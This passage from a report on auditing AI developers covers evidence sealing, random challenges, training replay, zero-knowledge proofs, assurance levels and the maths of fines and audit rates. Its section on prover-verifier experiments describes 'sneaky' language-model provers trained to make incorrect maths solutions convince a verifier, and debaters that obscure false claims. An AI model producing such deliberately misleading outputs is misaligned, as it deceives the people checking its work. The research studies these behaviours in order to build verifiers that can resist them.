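- all of these fingerprints match.

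If any of this evidence is missing, the auditor rejects the claim. The rule is complete for the narrowed claim, because a developer that released exactly what it tested can meet every condition. A developer that compressed its model after the test will fail, but its claim is false, and it can repeat the test on the compressed version. The rule is sound if the machines the auditor examined are the ones that ran the test and serve customers. Confirming that they are is part of securing the evidence.

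The rule proves only this claim. The test may still have been too easy, or the model may have failed other tests, and the auditor needs separate rules for claims about either.

### Rules that sometimes make mistakes

Real rules produce errors, so the auditor should test its rule before relying on it. It could stage cases in which it knows the truth and have some of its own staff play the developer. Suppose it stages 40 true claims and 40 false ones, and the rule rejects 2 of the true claims and accepts 4 of the false ones. The average error rates are then 5 percent for true claims and 10 percent for false ones.

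The averages may hide a serious flaw. Suppose the 40 false claims were of ten kinds, with four cases of each, and the rule's four mistakes were all on one kind, in which the files matched but the settings had changed. The rule accepts that kind of false claim every time, and a developer that knows the rule will choose that kind. Soundness therefore depends on the kind of false claim the rule handles worst. Even rejecting all 40 would not prove the rule sound, since a rule that wrongly accepted 7 percent of false claims would still reject all 40 about one time in eighteen.

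*Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) shows that the original theorem requires a rule with no errors. Once verifiers can act at random and make mistakes, an equilibrium need not be a valid protocol, and vice versa. One reason is that a verifier that minimises its average loss may do worse on rare cases in order to do better on common ones.

They restore the link by changing the losses. Let e be the highest error rate for any true claim and s the highest for any false claim. The verifier tries to minimise e + s, and the prover tries to minimise e − s. They call a protocol valid if e + s is less than 1. They prove that the valid protocols are exactly the approximate equilibria of this game when the verifier commits first. In an approximate equilibrium, each player comes within a set tolerance of its best possible result.

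Validity requires only that the verifier be more likely to accept any true claim than any false one. A rule that always accepts one kind of false claim, as in the staged trial, fails even this test because s is then 1. An auditor would want both error rates to be far lower than validity requires.

Hammond and Adam-Day also let the verifier ask questions over several rounds, whereas Anil and colleagues allow only one message from the prover. In theory, a verifier that can ask questions and tolerate a small chance of error can check what experts believe is a much larger class of problems than one that receives a single message. An auditor can similarly interview staff and ask for further records. Its acceptance rule then has to specify which documents it needs, how it will choose its questions, and how it will judge the answers.

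### Experiments with language models

The theory assumes players that respond perfectly, so researchers have tested whether real networks learn anything like a sound rule. In one experiment by Anil and colleagues, each picture contained a small plus sign in one of two colours. The verifier had to name the colour but could examine only part of the picture, and the prover told it where to look. After training, the researchers froze the verifier and tried to fool it in two ways, by training the prover further and by searching directly for messages that would work. In the best of four training runs, the verifier scored 1.0 and 0.99 out of 1 for resisting false claims on these two tests. A verifier trained with a prover that always helped scored 0.

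The same could happen to an auditor that tests its rule only on cooperative companies. The rule may work well with them and still give no protection against a dishonest one. A better test is to freeze the rule and give a team plenty of time to defeat it.

*Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to language models of the GPT-4 family, which now belong to an earlier generation. The prover wrote solutions to grade-school maths problems, and a smaller model acted as the verifier. In its "helpful" role, the prover earned rewards for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and in its "sneaky" role, for incorrect solutions that convinced it. In each round, the researchers trained a verifier on correct and incorrect solutions from earlier rounds, then trained the prover against it.

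The verifiers became harder to fool over the rounds. The researchers attacked them with three kinds of newly trained sneaky prover. After the initial round, no attack succeeded within 8,000 training steps against verifiers a hundredth of the prover's size, measured by the computing power used in training. Against verifiers a thousandth of its size, two of the three attacks worked until round four. Training became unstable with a verifier a ten-thousandth of the prover's size. A verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust, perhaps because the prover could predict its mistakes too easily.

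The researchers then asked 75 people to judge solutions, giving them 45 seconds for each, and collected 15,983 judgements. People judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately as training went on. When the researchers rewarded a prover only for correct answers, its solutions became harder for people to judge. In a pilot study, people also became worse at spotting errors in the sneaky prover's solutions, but the study had only ten participants and its design had flaws.

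In one of their failed attempts, which used a different reward scheme, the helpful and sneaky provers developed such different styles that a small model could tell them apart. The researchers suspect that the verifier learned to recognise the styles instead of checking the maths. An auditor that studies past scandals might likewise learn what dishonest reports used to look like, which would not help it catch a developer whose dishonest report looks normal.

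Making solutions easy to check reduced accuracy, a loss Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the accuracy of the 2024 prover at 60 percent, compared with 80 percent for a model trained only to be correct. To try to avoid this loss, they use a solver to find the answer and a translator to turn its solution into one that a verifier can check, keeping the same answer. In their tests with small models, the solver got 57.0 percent of problems right and the solver and translator together got 56.9 percent, while a prover trained in the ordinary game got 22.3 percent. They suggest that the ordinary prover may also have scored lower because it could not reason before writing its proof. They did not test whether people found the translated solutions easier to check.

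A developer could divide its work in the same way, with one team building and testing the model and another preparing evidence for the auditor. The engineers would not have to change how they work, but the auditor would also need to check that the evidence matches the original work, as the translator's answers did 99.8 percent of the time.

Hammond and Adam-Day tested several protocols on computer programs, some of which contained a subtle bug. GPT-4o was the prover and the smaller GPT-4o-mini was the verifier. The best protocols, which let the verifier question one or two provers, improved its accuracy by about 11 percent over a verifier trained alone.

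In these experiments, the researchers knew the correct answers and could train on thousands of examples. An auditor has few past cases in which it knows for certain whether a developer told the truth. The experiments suggest that a weaker verifier can learn to check a stronger prover, but they do not show how well an auditor could learn to do this from so few cases.

### When the prover leads

Some claims, such as a developer's whole argument that its model is safe, are too big to check with a short list of documents. One approach is to have two AI systems debate the claim, breaking it into smaller claims until a person can judge one of them. But a dishonest debater can break up a false claim in a way that stops its opponent from finding the false part. For example, it might claim that a very large number is prime when the number is really the product of two large primes. It divides the possible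 factors into ranges and claims that each range contains none. Its opponent can quickly test that the number is not prime, so it knows that one of these claims is false, but it cannot tell which because finding the factors would take far too much computation.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) proposes a debate in which a prover breaks its argument into subclaims. Its opponent, the estimator, gives a probability for each subclaim but doesn't have to find the false one. The prover then has to say whether a probability is too high or too low, and it gains only if it is right. The debate continues with a subclaim the prover chooses, until a human judges the last one.

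Suppose one of ten subclaims is false and neither side knows which. The estimator can give each a 10 percent chance of being false. The prover will probably pick a true one, where the estimate is off by only 0.1. If the prover does the same in the next round, the error shrinks to 0.01. The prover therefore gains very little from a confusing argument.

In this game, the prover chooses its strategy first. An honest prover loses nothing by this, because it can win whatever the estimator does. To defeat a dishonest prover, Brown-Cohen and colleagues construct an estimator by playing the prover repeatedly against itself, which they can do only once the prover's strategy is fixed. They prove that in every approximate equilibrium of this game, the prover answers almost all questions correctly, provided that it can answer the subclaims and its argument is stable.

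An argument is stable if small doubts about its parts cause only small doubts about its conclusion. Suppose two thirds of all studies find that a drug works. To overturn this majority, a critic would have to discredit a quarter of the supporting studies. If each supporting study has at most a 1 percent chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a 4 percent chance of being wrong. A correct argument that is less stable may lose the debate, so the method errs on the side of rejection. The way an earlier version of the paper defined stability caused a mistake in its main theorem. The 2026 version corrects this mistake.

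This is consistent with the case for letting the auditor lead, because the designers fix the rules of the debate, the rewards and the human's role before either debater chooses a strategy. By contrast, in the prover-first game that leads to flooding, the verifier has no rule until the prover has chosen. An auditor could do as the debate's designers do and commit to a procedure for judging safety arguments, then let its assessors respond to whatever argument the developer makes. It could also require the argument to be stable, so that the developer could not rely on a long chain of uncertain steps.

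### From the theorem to a company

The theorem on leading verifiers assumes that a complete and sound rule exists. Such a rule may not exist for some claims, such as the claim that the developer has never concealed a failed test. Committing first does not create one, so the auditor then has to choose between rejecting some true claims and accepting some false ones. The auditor can sometimes avoid this choice by narrowing the claim, for example to tests on certain machines between certain dates.

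The game also has no fines. In the experiment with the plus signs, the prover pointed to the most convincing part of the picture even when the claim was false, because it lost nothing by trying. Without a fine, a false claim is worth attempting if it has any chance of success, so the rule has to be perfectly sound. A fine relaxes this requirement. If the gain is 100 and the fine is 300, the hypothetical developer profits on average from a false claim only if its chance of success is above 75 percent.

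Checking the prover's message costs the verifier nothing in the game, whereas each audit of the invented developer costs 10. Suppose the auditor applies its rule to 51 percent of claims and accepts the rest unexamined. If the rule wrongly accepts 10 percent of false claims, a false claim has a 0.49 + 0.51 × 0.1 = 54.1 percent chance of success. Without a fine, that chance would be far too high, because a false claim would earn the developer 54.1 on average. With the fine, the developer loses an average of 0.459 × 300 − 0.541 × 100 = 83.6 per false claim. This assumes that the auditor can prove that every false claim it rejects is false. If it rejects a claim only because evidence is missing, it cannot fairly impose the fine, since an honest developer may also have lost a record.

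Finally, the prover in the game has to take part, but a company may be able to refuse. Suppose cooperating with the auditor costs the developer 5, and the rule wrongly rejects 5 percent of true claims. If acceptance is worth 20, a developer with a true claim gains 0.95 × 20 − 5 = 14 by taking part. If acceptance is worth only 4, it loses 1.2, so it will refuse even though its claim is true. The auditor then can't conclude much from a refusal, and a dishonest developer can refuse without looking suspicious. Publishing a good rule doesn't solve this, so a regulator or the developer's customers would have to make acceptance worth more, for instance by requiring it before a release or a purchase.

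## Securing evidence the developer cannot select or alter

The auditor can apply an acceptance rule only to the evidence it receives. If the developer chooses that evidence, or can edit it beforehand, even a good rule will miss violations.

Suppose a developer has 200 records of safety tests, five of them falsified, and the auditor can recognise any falsified record it sees. If the developer picks ten records to show the auditor, it will pick honest ones, and the auditor will find no falsified records. If the auditor picks ten at random instead, it has about a 23 percent chance of finding at least one.

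Auditing more often cannot always make up for a low detection rate. The hypothetical developer profits from concealment unless its chance of being caught is at least 25 percent, so an auditor whose audits detect concealment less often than that could not deter it even by auditing every time.

### The order of sealing and challenge

To choose the evidence itself, the auditor needs a fixed set of records to choose from. The procedure has four steps:

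1. The developer seals its records. It computes fingerprints of the model's weights (the numbers a model learns in training), its training logs and its test results, and lodges them with the auditor. The files stay with the developer.
2. The auditor draws a random challenge, such as ten record numbers out of 200.
3. The developer opens the records named in the challenge by handing over the files.
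4. The auditor recomputes the fingerprints to confirm that these are the sealed files. It then checks their contents, for example by repeating a test and comparing the results.

If ten records are drawn for checking before the developer seals the full set, the developer can correct those ten first. The same danger arises when the auditor tests a model. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) points out that a developer that sees the test material before fixing the weights can train the model to do well on it. In the paper's design, the developer seals the weights before the auditor chooses the test.

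If the developer opens records before the draw, it decides which ones to open, and the auditor again sees only honest ones. If the auditor checks before the records are opened, it has no files to check and has to rely on the developer's summary. Any other swap puts at least one of these pairs of steps in the wrong order. For example, a developer that opens its records before sealing them can edit them in between, and the fingerprints will match the edited files.

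In *REPLAYAUDIT*, Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) add a step at the start where both sides agree on the model, the data, the training settings and the sampling rule. Each record also contains the fingerprint of the previous one, so nobody can later insert or remove a record unnoticed. Xia and colleagues warn that the developer must not be able to lodge several seals and choose among them after seeing the random numbers, because this would have the same effect as making the draw before the seal. The auditor should acknowledge one seal and refuse replacements. The developer must also be unable to predict or influence the draw.

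Without a penalty for missing files, a developer could claim to have lost any file the auditor drew that it did not want checked. In the procedure of Xia and colleagues, a missing file leads to rejection. Sealing also makes it fair to add a fine, since a developer that has lodged a file's fingerprint has claimed to hold that file. The contract can require the developer to keep backups until the audit is over and penalise it for any loss.

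### What ten draws can find

Xia and colleagues calculate the detection rate for 200 sealed records, of which the auditor draws ten. If five are bad, the first draw misses them with probability 195/200, the second with probability 194/199, and so on. The detection rate is

d = 1 − (195/200 × 194/199 × … × 186/191) = 0.228.

If gains and losses are arranged as in the invented developer's game, evasion loses money on average when F/G is greater than (1 − d)/d, where F is the loss if evasion is detected, G is the gain if it isn't, and d is the probability of detection. The last column of this table uses the same sampling formula to show how many draws would give at least an even chance of detection.

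| Bad records among 200 | Detection rate with 10 draws | Loss must exceed the gain by a factor of | Draws needed for a 50 percent detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.00% | 19 | 100 |
| 5 | 22.83% | 3.38 | 26 |
| 10 | 40.85% | 1.45 | 14 |

A fine of three times its gain would deter the hypothetical developer from falsifying ten records but not five. The developer chooses how many records to falsify, and will falsify as few as it can. One false test result may be enough to get a model released, and the auditor would have to open half of all the records for an even chance of finding it. Breaking the rules throughout a long training run leaves many more bad records, so random sampling is better at checking long processes than single events.

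The calculation assumes that the developer has fixed the bad records before the draw, that every record is equally likely to be drawn, and that the auditor always recognises a bad one. It also assumes that the developer commits a single violation, cares only about average outcomes, ignores its future dealings with the auditor and cannot escape the penalty. Xia and colleagues did not set up a way to collect a penalty.

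Finally, the calculation assumes that the audit is certain to happen. If the audit rate is 0.51, the chance of catching ten bad records falls from 40.85 percent to 20.8 percent (0.51 × 0.4085). The loss would then have to be 3.8 times the gain, and the invented developer's fine would be too small.

### Replaying parts of a training run

Xia and colleagues designed their system for customers who pay another company to fine-tune a model, or train an existing model further for a particular purpose. The company seals a record of every training step and regularly saves the complete state of the training. To check a step, the auditor loads the last state saved before it, repeats the training from there and compares the results with the sealed records, which must match exactly.

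The researchers tested this on a model with 7 billion weights, which they fine-tuned for 100 steps. They planted three violations: a false report of the model's prediction error, a false report of how much the weights had changed, and a skipped update. The random challenge covered ten steps. The auditing program accepted the first seven and rejected the eighth, where the record showed no change in the weights but the replay produced one. The program then stopped before reaching the skipped update, which was also among the ten. Separate checks aimed at the other two violations caught both.

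Training took 363 seconds, and the audit took about 145 even though it stopped early. The audit had to replay 34 steps to check eight because each replay starts from a saved state. The company also has to run its calculations so that they always give exactly the same result. Together with the record-keeping, this slowed training of the 7-billion-weight model by 13.4 to 49.9 percent, depending on the length of the training texts. The sealing accounted for less than 1 percent.

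Replays matched the original training in all 2,100 steps the researchers tested, on models with 7 to 14 billion weights. But the auditor needs the same type of hardware and software as the company and sees the data and weights used in the replay. The experiments were also short runs that adjusted only a small set of added weights, so they provide little evidence about what it would cost to audit months of training at a frontier developer.

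The auditor can try to save effort by sampling mostly steps with unusual sealed values. On a model with 1.5 billion weights, this cut audit time by 49 and 67 percent in two cases where the company had secretly changed the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights. When the company had skipped updates, the same method took 38 percent longer because the skipped steps did not stand out. The researchers also chose the sample sizes knowing where the violations were, which a real auditor would not. A company that writes its own reports can make them look ordinary, so an auditor that uses them to choose steps lets the company influence the selection again. Xia and colleagues limit this danger by drawing part of the sample from all the remaining records.

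### Earlier checks on training

The idea of checking a training run against sealed records predates this system. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposed monitoring the specialised chips that developers use to train large models. Software built into each chip would save copies of the weights at random times and store their fingerprints. The developer would keep a training transcript, including the data, settings and intermediate versions of the model. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips and ask the developer for a transcript that explained the fingerprints on them.

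Here too, a larger violation is easier to find. Shavit calculated how many inspections a year would give a 90 percent chance of catching a forbidden run within 30 days of its end, for a developer with 100,000 chips. A run the size of the one that produced GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, would require about 24,300 inspections, but a run 400 times larger would require only 60. He presented this as a design with several unsolved problems, including how to check a transcript without repeating the entire training run.

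Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, offered a partial solution to the problem of a developer inventing a false transcript that ends in the right weights. Their method uses a fingerprint of the training data to set the model's random starting weights and the order of the data. Changing one item in the data would change both, so the false transcript would no longer fit.

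The other test relies on the fact that a model is temporarily better at predicting text it has just been trained on. If an intermediate version shows no such advantage on the data it has supposedly just seen, the auditor has reason to suspect the transcript and can repeat that part of the training. With a sample of 1 percent of the data, the new tests require about 1.3 percent of the computing power used in training.

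Choi and colleagues ran their main experiments on a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights, which is tiny by current standards. Their tests can miss small amounts of undeclared data, and they do not claim that the tests would withstand every attack. The method also does not cover reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own attempts. This is a serious limit because developers now use reinforcement learning heavily to train frontier models.

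### Proofs that reveal nothing else

Transcripts and replays require the developer to show an auditor some of its most valuable secrets. A zero-knowledge proof avoids this because it shows mathematically that a statement is true without revealing anything else about the data behind it.

In the design by Liang and colleagues, the auditor first decides what to measure and which scores it will accept. The developer then seals the weights, the auditor chooses the test texts, and the developer returns a score with a proof that the sealed weights produced it. The auditor can check the proof without seeing the weights. The developer has a negligible chance of producing a valid proof for a false score or for different weights.

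Producing a proof took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Checking it took less than half a second. These times are for short texts and cover only the calculations the researchers measured. The proof also applies to a copy of the model with rounded weights.

The method is this fast because it proves only how the finished model performs, not how the developer trained it. Proving the training takes far longer. Liang and colleagues cite an earlier system that needed about 15 minutes for each training step of a small image-recognition network. Xia and colleagues cite a 2026 system for proving the fine-tuning of language models, whose developers reported 122 to 249 seconds per step. At that speed, proving 100 steps would take 3.4 to 6.9 hours.

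### Audits inside secure hardware

Another way to protect secrets is to run the audit in a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a computer that isolates a program and encrypts its memory. The hardware can sign a statement identifying the program it ran. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes running the auditor's tests on the developer's model in such an environment and publishing the signed results in a public registry. Users could then check that they are using the audited model. The developer would not have to reveal the model's weights, and the auditor would not have to reveal its test questions. A prototype ran typical audit tests on Llama 3.1, an openly available model from Meta.

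Trials with frontier developers are at an early stage. Brundage and colleagues report that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried a similar system on secure Nvidia chips, but only with small systems not in commercial use.

Secure hardware is harder to rely on when the developer owns the machines, as it usually does. According to Shavit, hardware security experts generally accept that someone with unlimited physical access to a chip can defeat its protections. He therefore wants inspectors to examine chips for signs of tampering, which most physical attacks would leave. An auditor that uses secure hardware has to trust the chip's manufacturer and the people who guard or inspect the machines.

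| Method | What a successful check shows | What the auditor needs |
|---|---|---|
| Replaying sampled steps | The steps it replayed match the records | Data, weights and matching hardware |
| Testing a training transcript | The declared data probably produced the model, apart from small additions | Data, weights and intermediate versions |
| Zero-knowledge proof of a score | The sealed weights achieved this score on the auditor's test | A complete and correct proof system |
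| Secure hardware | A known program produced this result from this model | Trust in the manufacturer and in physical security |

### What sealing leaves out

In all these methods, a seal proves that a record is unchanged, but not that it was true or that the developer sealed everything.

Replay can catch a false record if the auditor samples it, but it shows only whether the training matched the record. In simulations by Xia and colleagues, the audit never flagged harmful training data that the company had included in the sealed dataset from the start, because the company had followed the agreed procedure and the replay did not test whether that procedure was safe.

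Omission is harder to deal with. Suppose the developer runs 201 tests, fails one and seals only the other 200. The auditor could open every sealed record and still find nothing wrong. Shavit's scheme has the same weakness if a developer trains a model on chips the inspectors do not know about.

The detection rate therefore depends on the weakest part of the audit. If random draws would expose a falsified record half the time, but the auditor would discover an unsealed test only one time in five, the developer will leave the test out of the sealed records. The detection rate is then 0.2 rather than 0.5. Even if the auditor always audits, the developer gains 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 300 = 20 on average by concealing. Drawing more sealed records would not help, because the test is not among them.

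To find omissions, the auditor needs information from outside the sealed set. Brundage and colleagues suggest compute accounting, which compares a company's use of computing power with the work it has declared. For example, if a developer's test machines ran for 10,000 hours and its sealed records cover only 9,200, the developer has 800 hours to account for. The method works better for training runs than for tests, because a measurement error of 1 percent, or 100 hours in this example, would hide a five-hour test.

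To detect small omissions, the auditor has to rely more on people and documents. Brundage and colleagues recommend comparing public and private documents, protecting employees who report concealment and paying rewards for such reports. They also say an auditor should draw unfavourable conclusions when a company refuses access without a good reason. The auditor could also require the developer to register every test before running it, so that the auditor could see if a result was missing. The developer's machines would have to refuse unregistered tests, because otherwise the developer could skip registration.

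Failures in this part of the audit may show up as unexplained computing time, tests that staff mention but no record describes, a drop in sealed records per release, or missing files. If a developer had accidentally lost two of its 200 records, a random draw of ten would include at least one of them only about 10 percent of the time, so missing files in audit after audit would suggest that the losses are not accidental.

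### The AI Assurance Levels

An auditor with more access can make more of these checks. Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit can provide. The last column of the table lists detection rates for deliberate concealment at each level. These rates are an interpretation, since Brundage and colleagues do not give any.

| Level | Access and duration | Can detect | Cannot detect | Likely detection rate for concealment |
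|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Queries to several versions of a system, and some internal information; a few weeks to a few months | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; obvious gaps between policies and documents | Intentional concealment; undisclosed systems; differences between documents and practice | Close to 0 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Partial access to the workings of key systems, samples of logs, internal documents and staff interviews; at least several months | Negligence; selective reporting of results; departures from policy in the areas examined | Problems outside those areas; long-running concealment; sophisticated fraud | Low overall, higher in the areas examined |
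| AAL-3, high | Full access to models, training data and computing records, and to all relevant staff; several years | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself; collusion among several parties | Above one half |
| AAL-4, very high | Tamper-evident logs throughout the company, several independent teams and surprise inspections; continuous | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs and selective disclosure | Entirely new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography | Close to 1 |

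Suppose the detection rates for the invented developer are 0.02 at AAL-1, 0.2 at AAL-2, 0.6 at AAL-3 and 0.95 at AAL-4. If the auditor always audits, a developer that conceals gains 92 at AAL-1 and 20 at AAL-2, but loses 140 at AAL-3 and 280 at AAL-4. With this gain and fine, deterrence therefore starts between AAL-2 and AAL-3. The detection rate of 0.5 used for the invented developer so far is optimistic for an audit at AAL-1 or AAL-2.

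The higher levels are not yet available. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 achievable and expected AAL-2 to be achievable by mid-2026. They thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if significant investment began soon. They estimate that an audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 at AAL-1, $1 million or more at AAL-2, and several million dollars a year at AAL-3 and AAL-4, but call these figures very uncertain. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

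An auditor limited to AAL-2 can still achieve a higher detection rate on a narrow claim. For example, it could have the developer run all of one model's release tests on machines the auditor monitors, seal each result as it appears, and then open a random half of the records. The auditor would then have a 50% chance of finding a single falsified result. It would have less time for the rest of the company, where its detection rate would stay low.

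## Setting the audit rate and the penalty

An auditor that has estimated its detection rate can work out how often to audit and how large the penalty has to be. A larger penalty allows fewer audits, but laws, courts and the developer's finances limit its size. Sometimes even constant auditing can't compensate for a penalty that is too small.

### The basic condition

At an audit rate p and a detection rate d, a developer with a gain of G and a fine of F expects to gain G − pd(G + F) by concealing a failure. The no-profitable-evasion condition is therefore

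pd ≥ G/(G + F).

For the invented developer, the chance of being caught, pd, has to be at least 0.25. If the detection rate fell from 0.5 to 0.3, the required audit rate would rise from 0.5 to 0.83. Below a detection rate of 0.25, the auditor needs better access or a larger fine.

The required audit rate also depends on how much false and honest reports cost to prepare. *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (Bańka and Chudziak, 2026) studies an AI trader that sends proposals to an AI risk manager, which audits some of the trader's claims. Its payoff formulas give the condition pd(G + F) ≥ G − K, where K is how much more a false report costs to prepare than an honest one. (The inequality printed in the paper mistakenly adds K.) If the invented developer had to spend 20 more on making false records look consistent, an audit rate of 0.4 would be enough. If honest reporting cost 20 more than false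 reporting, the rate would have to be 0.6. Auditors therefore have a reason to make honest reports easier to prepare.

### When the developer keeps its gain

The basic condition assumes that a developer loses its gain when the auditor catches it. But by then it may have signed up customers or overtaken a rival, and a fine will not undo that. If it keeps the gain, concealment does not pay when

G − pdF ≤ 0, or pd ≥ G/F.

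For the invented developer, pd then has to be at least one third, so the audit rate has to be at least two thirds. If the fine is smaller than the gain from concealment, the developer is better off concealing even if the auditor is certain to detect it.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies this version to companies that handle personal data in India. In its example, a company would save 100 million rupees a year by not complying, but would face a 15 percent chance of a breach that leads to a penalty. That would mean a fine of 2.5 billion rupees and a reputational loss of 1 billion. The expected loss from not complying is 525 million rupees, so the company complies. It would still comply if the chance were 3 percent. The book concludes that the regulator should worry about its ability to detect violations rather than the size of the fine.

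That conclusion depends on a fine 25 times as large as the saving. The invented developer's fine is only three times its gain, and a company hiding a serious flaw in its main product could gain more than any fine it faces.

### False alarms

Until now, the auditor has never accused a developer that complied. Suppose instead that an audit wrongly finds a violation with probability a, and the developer has to pay the fine. A compliant developer then expects to lose paF, so concealment does not pay if

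(1 − pd)G − pdF ≤ −paF, or p[d(G + F) − aF] ≥ G.

With a = 0.1, the invented developer requires an audit rate of 100/170, or about 0.59. False alarms weaken deterrence because a compliant developer can still be fined. If more than a third of audits of compliant developers produced a false alarm, no audit rate would be enough to deter violations.

A larger fine would reduce the number of audits but would cost honest developers more, as this table shows for a = 0.1.

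| Fine, $ million | Required audit rate | Cost of audits | Compliant developer's expected fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0.91 | 9.1 | 13.6 |
| 300 | 0.59 | 5.9 | 17.6 |
| 900 | 0.24 | 2.4 | 22.0 |
| 3,000 | 0.08 | 0.8 | 24.0 |

An auditor that cared only about its own costs would choose the largest fine in the table, but one that gave equal weight to wrongful fines would choose the smallest. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) reaches a similar result for a firm that screens applicants, some of whom misrepresent themselves. If the firm does not bear the harm of false accusations, it chooses severe penalties and little checking, whereas a planner that counts this harm audits more and punishes less.

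The paper also finds that auditing beyond the rate needed for deterrence only adds false accusations, and that at still higher rates honest applicants stop applying. A developer in a voluntary scheme might similarly withdraw from audits.

Reducing false alarms is usually better than adjusting the fine. Suppose a second team reviews every accusation, confirming 95 percent of the true ones and dismissing 90 percent of the false ones. The detection rate falls to 0.475 and the false-alarm rate to 0.01. The required audit rate is then about 0.53, and a compliant developer's expected fine drops from 17.6 to 1.6. The auditor can also use the share of accusations that the second team dismisses to check whether the first team is making too many mistakes.

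### When the auditor does not know the gain

The developer knows how much it would gain by concealing a failure, but the auditor may not. An on-time release could be worth 100, or 600 if a large customer is about to choose between the developer and a rival. If it is worth 600, the developer gains 0.5 × 600 − 0.5 × 300 = 150 on average by concealing the failure, even if the auditor always audits. Deterring the developer would require either raising the fine from 300 to at least 600 or raising the detection rate from one half to at least two thirds.

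The auditor should plan for the largest plausible gain from concealing a failure, not the average gain. Suppose nine failures in ten are worth 100 to conceal and one is worth 600. If the auditor planned for the average of 150 and set an audit rate of two thirds, the developer would report the nine and conceal the tenth. The auditor could estimate the largest gain from the developer's sales forecasts and pending contracts.

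Another solution is to set the fine as a multiple of the gain. If the developer forfeits the gain and also pays a fine of k times the gain, the condition becomes pd ≥ 1/(1 + k), so the auditor can set its rate without knowing the gain in advance. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) mentions that China fines companies five to ten times their turnover from unlicensed exports. With a fine of five times the gain, pd would only have to be one sixth. However, somebody still has to measure the gain after the violation, which is easier for a shipment of goods than for a three-month lead over a rival.

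### A legal ceiling

Under Article 101 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission may fine a company that provides general-purpose AI models up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the ceiling is €1.5 billion.

| Gain from evasion | Required pd if the company forfeits the gain | Required pd if it keeps the gain |
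|---|---|---|
| €0.5 billion | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| €1.5 billion | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| €3 billion | 0.67 | no pd is enough |
| €6 billion | 0.80 | no pd is enough |

For a gain of €3 billion, pd must therefore be at least two thirds. An auditor with a detection rate of 0.5 or 0.6 could not deter this company even by auditing every time, and one with a detection rate of 0.95 would need an audit rate of about 0.7.

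The €15 million ceiling applies to companies with a turnover below €500 million. Deterring a young developer that has a turnover of €100 million and stands to gain €60 million would require a pd of 0.8, so small companies are not necessarily easier to deter.

The company may also expect to pay less than the maximum. The Commission has to consider how serious the violation was, how long it lasted, whether the fine is proportionate, and any relevant pledges the company made in a code of practice. It must also let the company respond to its preliminary findings. The Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. If the company with €3 billion to gain expects to pay half the maximum, the required pd rises to 0.8.

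The Commission can also fine a company that intentionally or negligently gives it misleading information or refuses access for an evaluation. This discourages companies from avoiding detection by turning evaluators away. But the same ceiling applies, so a company that could protect a gain of €3 billion by refusing would still keep €1.5 billion after paying the maximum fine. A company that refuses must therefore also be barred from releasing the model.

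### Blocked releases and other sanctions

If a regulator blocks or suspends a release, the developer loses at least part of its gain. A suspension that lasts longer than the delay the developer was trying to avoid acts as an additional penalty. If this penalty is worth B, the condition becomes pd ≥ G/(G + F + B).

Suppose the company in the EU example would lose €1.5 billion for each quarter its model was off the market. A nine-month suspension would add €4.5 billion to its loss, on top of the forfeited gain. The required pd would fall from two thirds to one third, and an auditor with a detection rate of 0.5 could deter the company with an audit rate of two thirds.

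A suspension can harm hospitals and other customers that depend on the model, and a wrongly accused developer could lose far more from it than from a fine. A regulator may therefore hesitate to order one, and the developer will take that into account. The threat of a suspension that applies only to new customers is weaker but more believable.

A regulator can also order the developer to correct the violation. *Governing AI Forgetting* (2026) analyses audits of whether a company has removed the influence of certain people's data from its model. A company that fails the audit pays a fine and still has to remove the data's influence, which makes the model less useful. The invented developer would similarly have to withdraw its model and fix the flaw. This would take away the gain from the violation, but the fine would still be needed, because without it a developer that was caught would be no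 worse off than if it had complied.

### Fines the developer does not pay

A company cannot pay more than it has. *Samurai Accountant* (Border and Sobel, 1987) includes this limit in a theory of how tax authorities or managers can extract money from someone whose wealth they cannot observe. Without the limit, a tax authority could deter evasion with very large penalties and very few audits.

If the law sets a fine of 900 but the hypothetical developer can pay only 200, the auditor has to use 200 in its calculation, which raises the required audit rate from 0.2 to two thirds. If the auditor instead assumed a fine of 900 and audited at a rate of 0.21, the developer would gain 68.5 on average from concealment.

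Political pressure can have the same effect. A government may not want to ruin a large employer or a supplier to its armed forces. If the developer expects to pay only half of a fine of 300, the required audit rate rises from 0.5 to 0.8. The auditor should therefore base F on the fines that similar companies have paid after appeals and settlements. It could also require the developer to deposit money with a third party before the audit begins, so that at least this part of the fine is certain to be available.

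### Choosing the punishment along with the audits

Das and colleagues prove that a higher penalty can never make a committed auditor worse off in their model. If the penalty doubles, the auditor can halve its audit rate, and the people it audits will behave as before. (Without commitment, the paradox of penalties can prevent this benefit.) But they assume that there are no false alarms and that threatening a severe punishment has no downside for the auditor.

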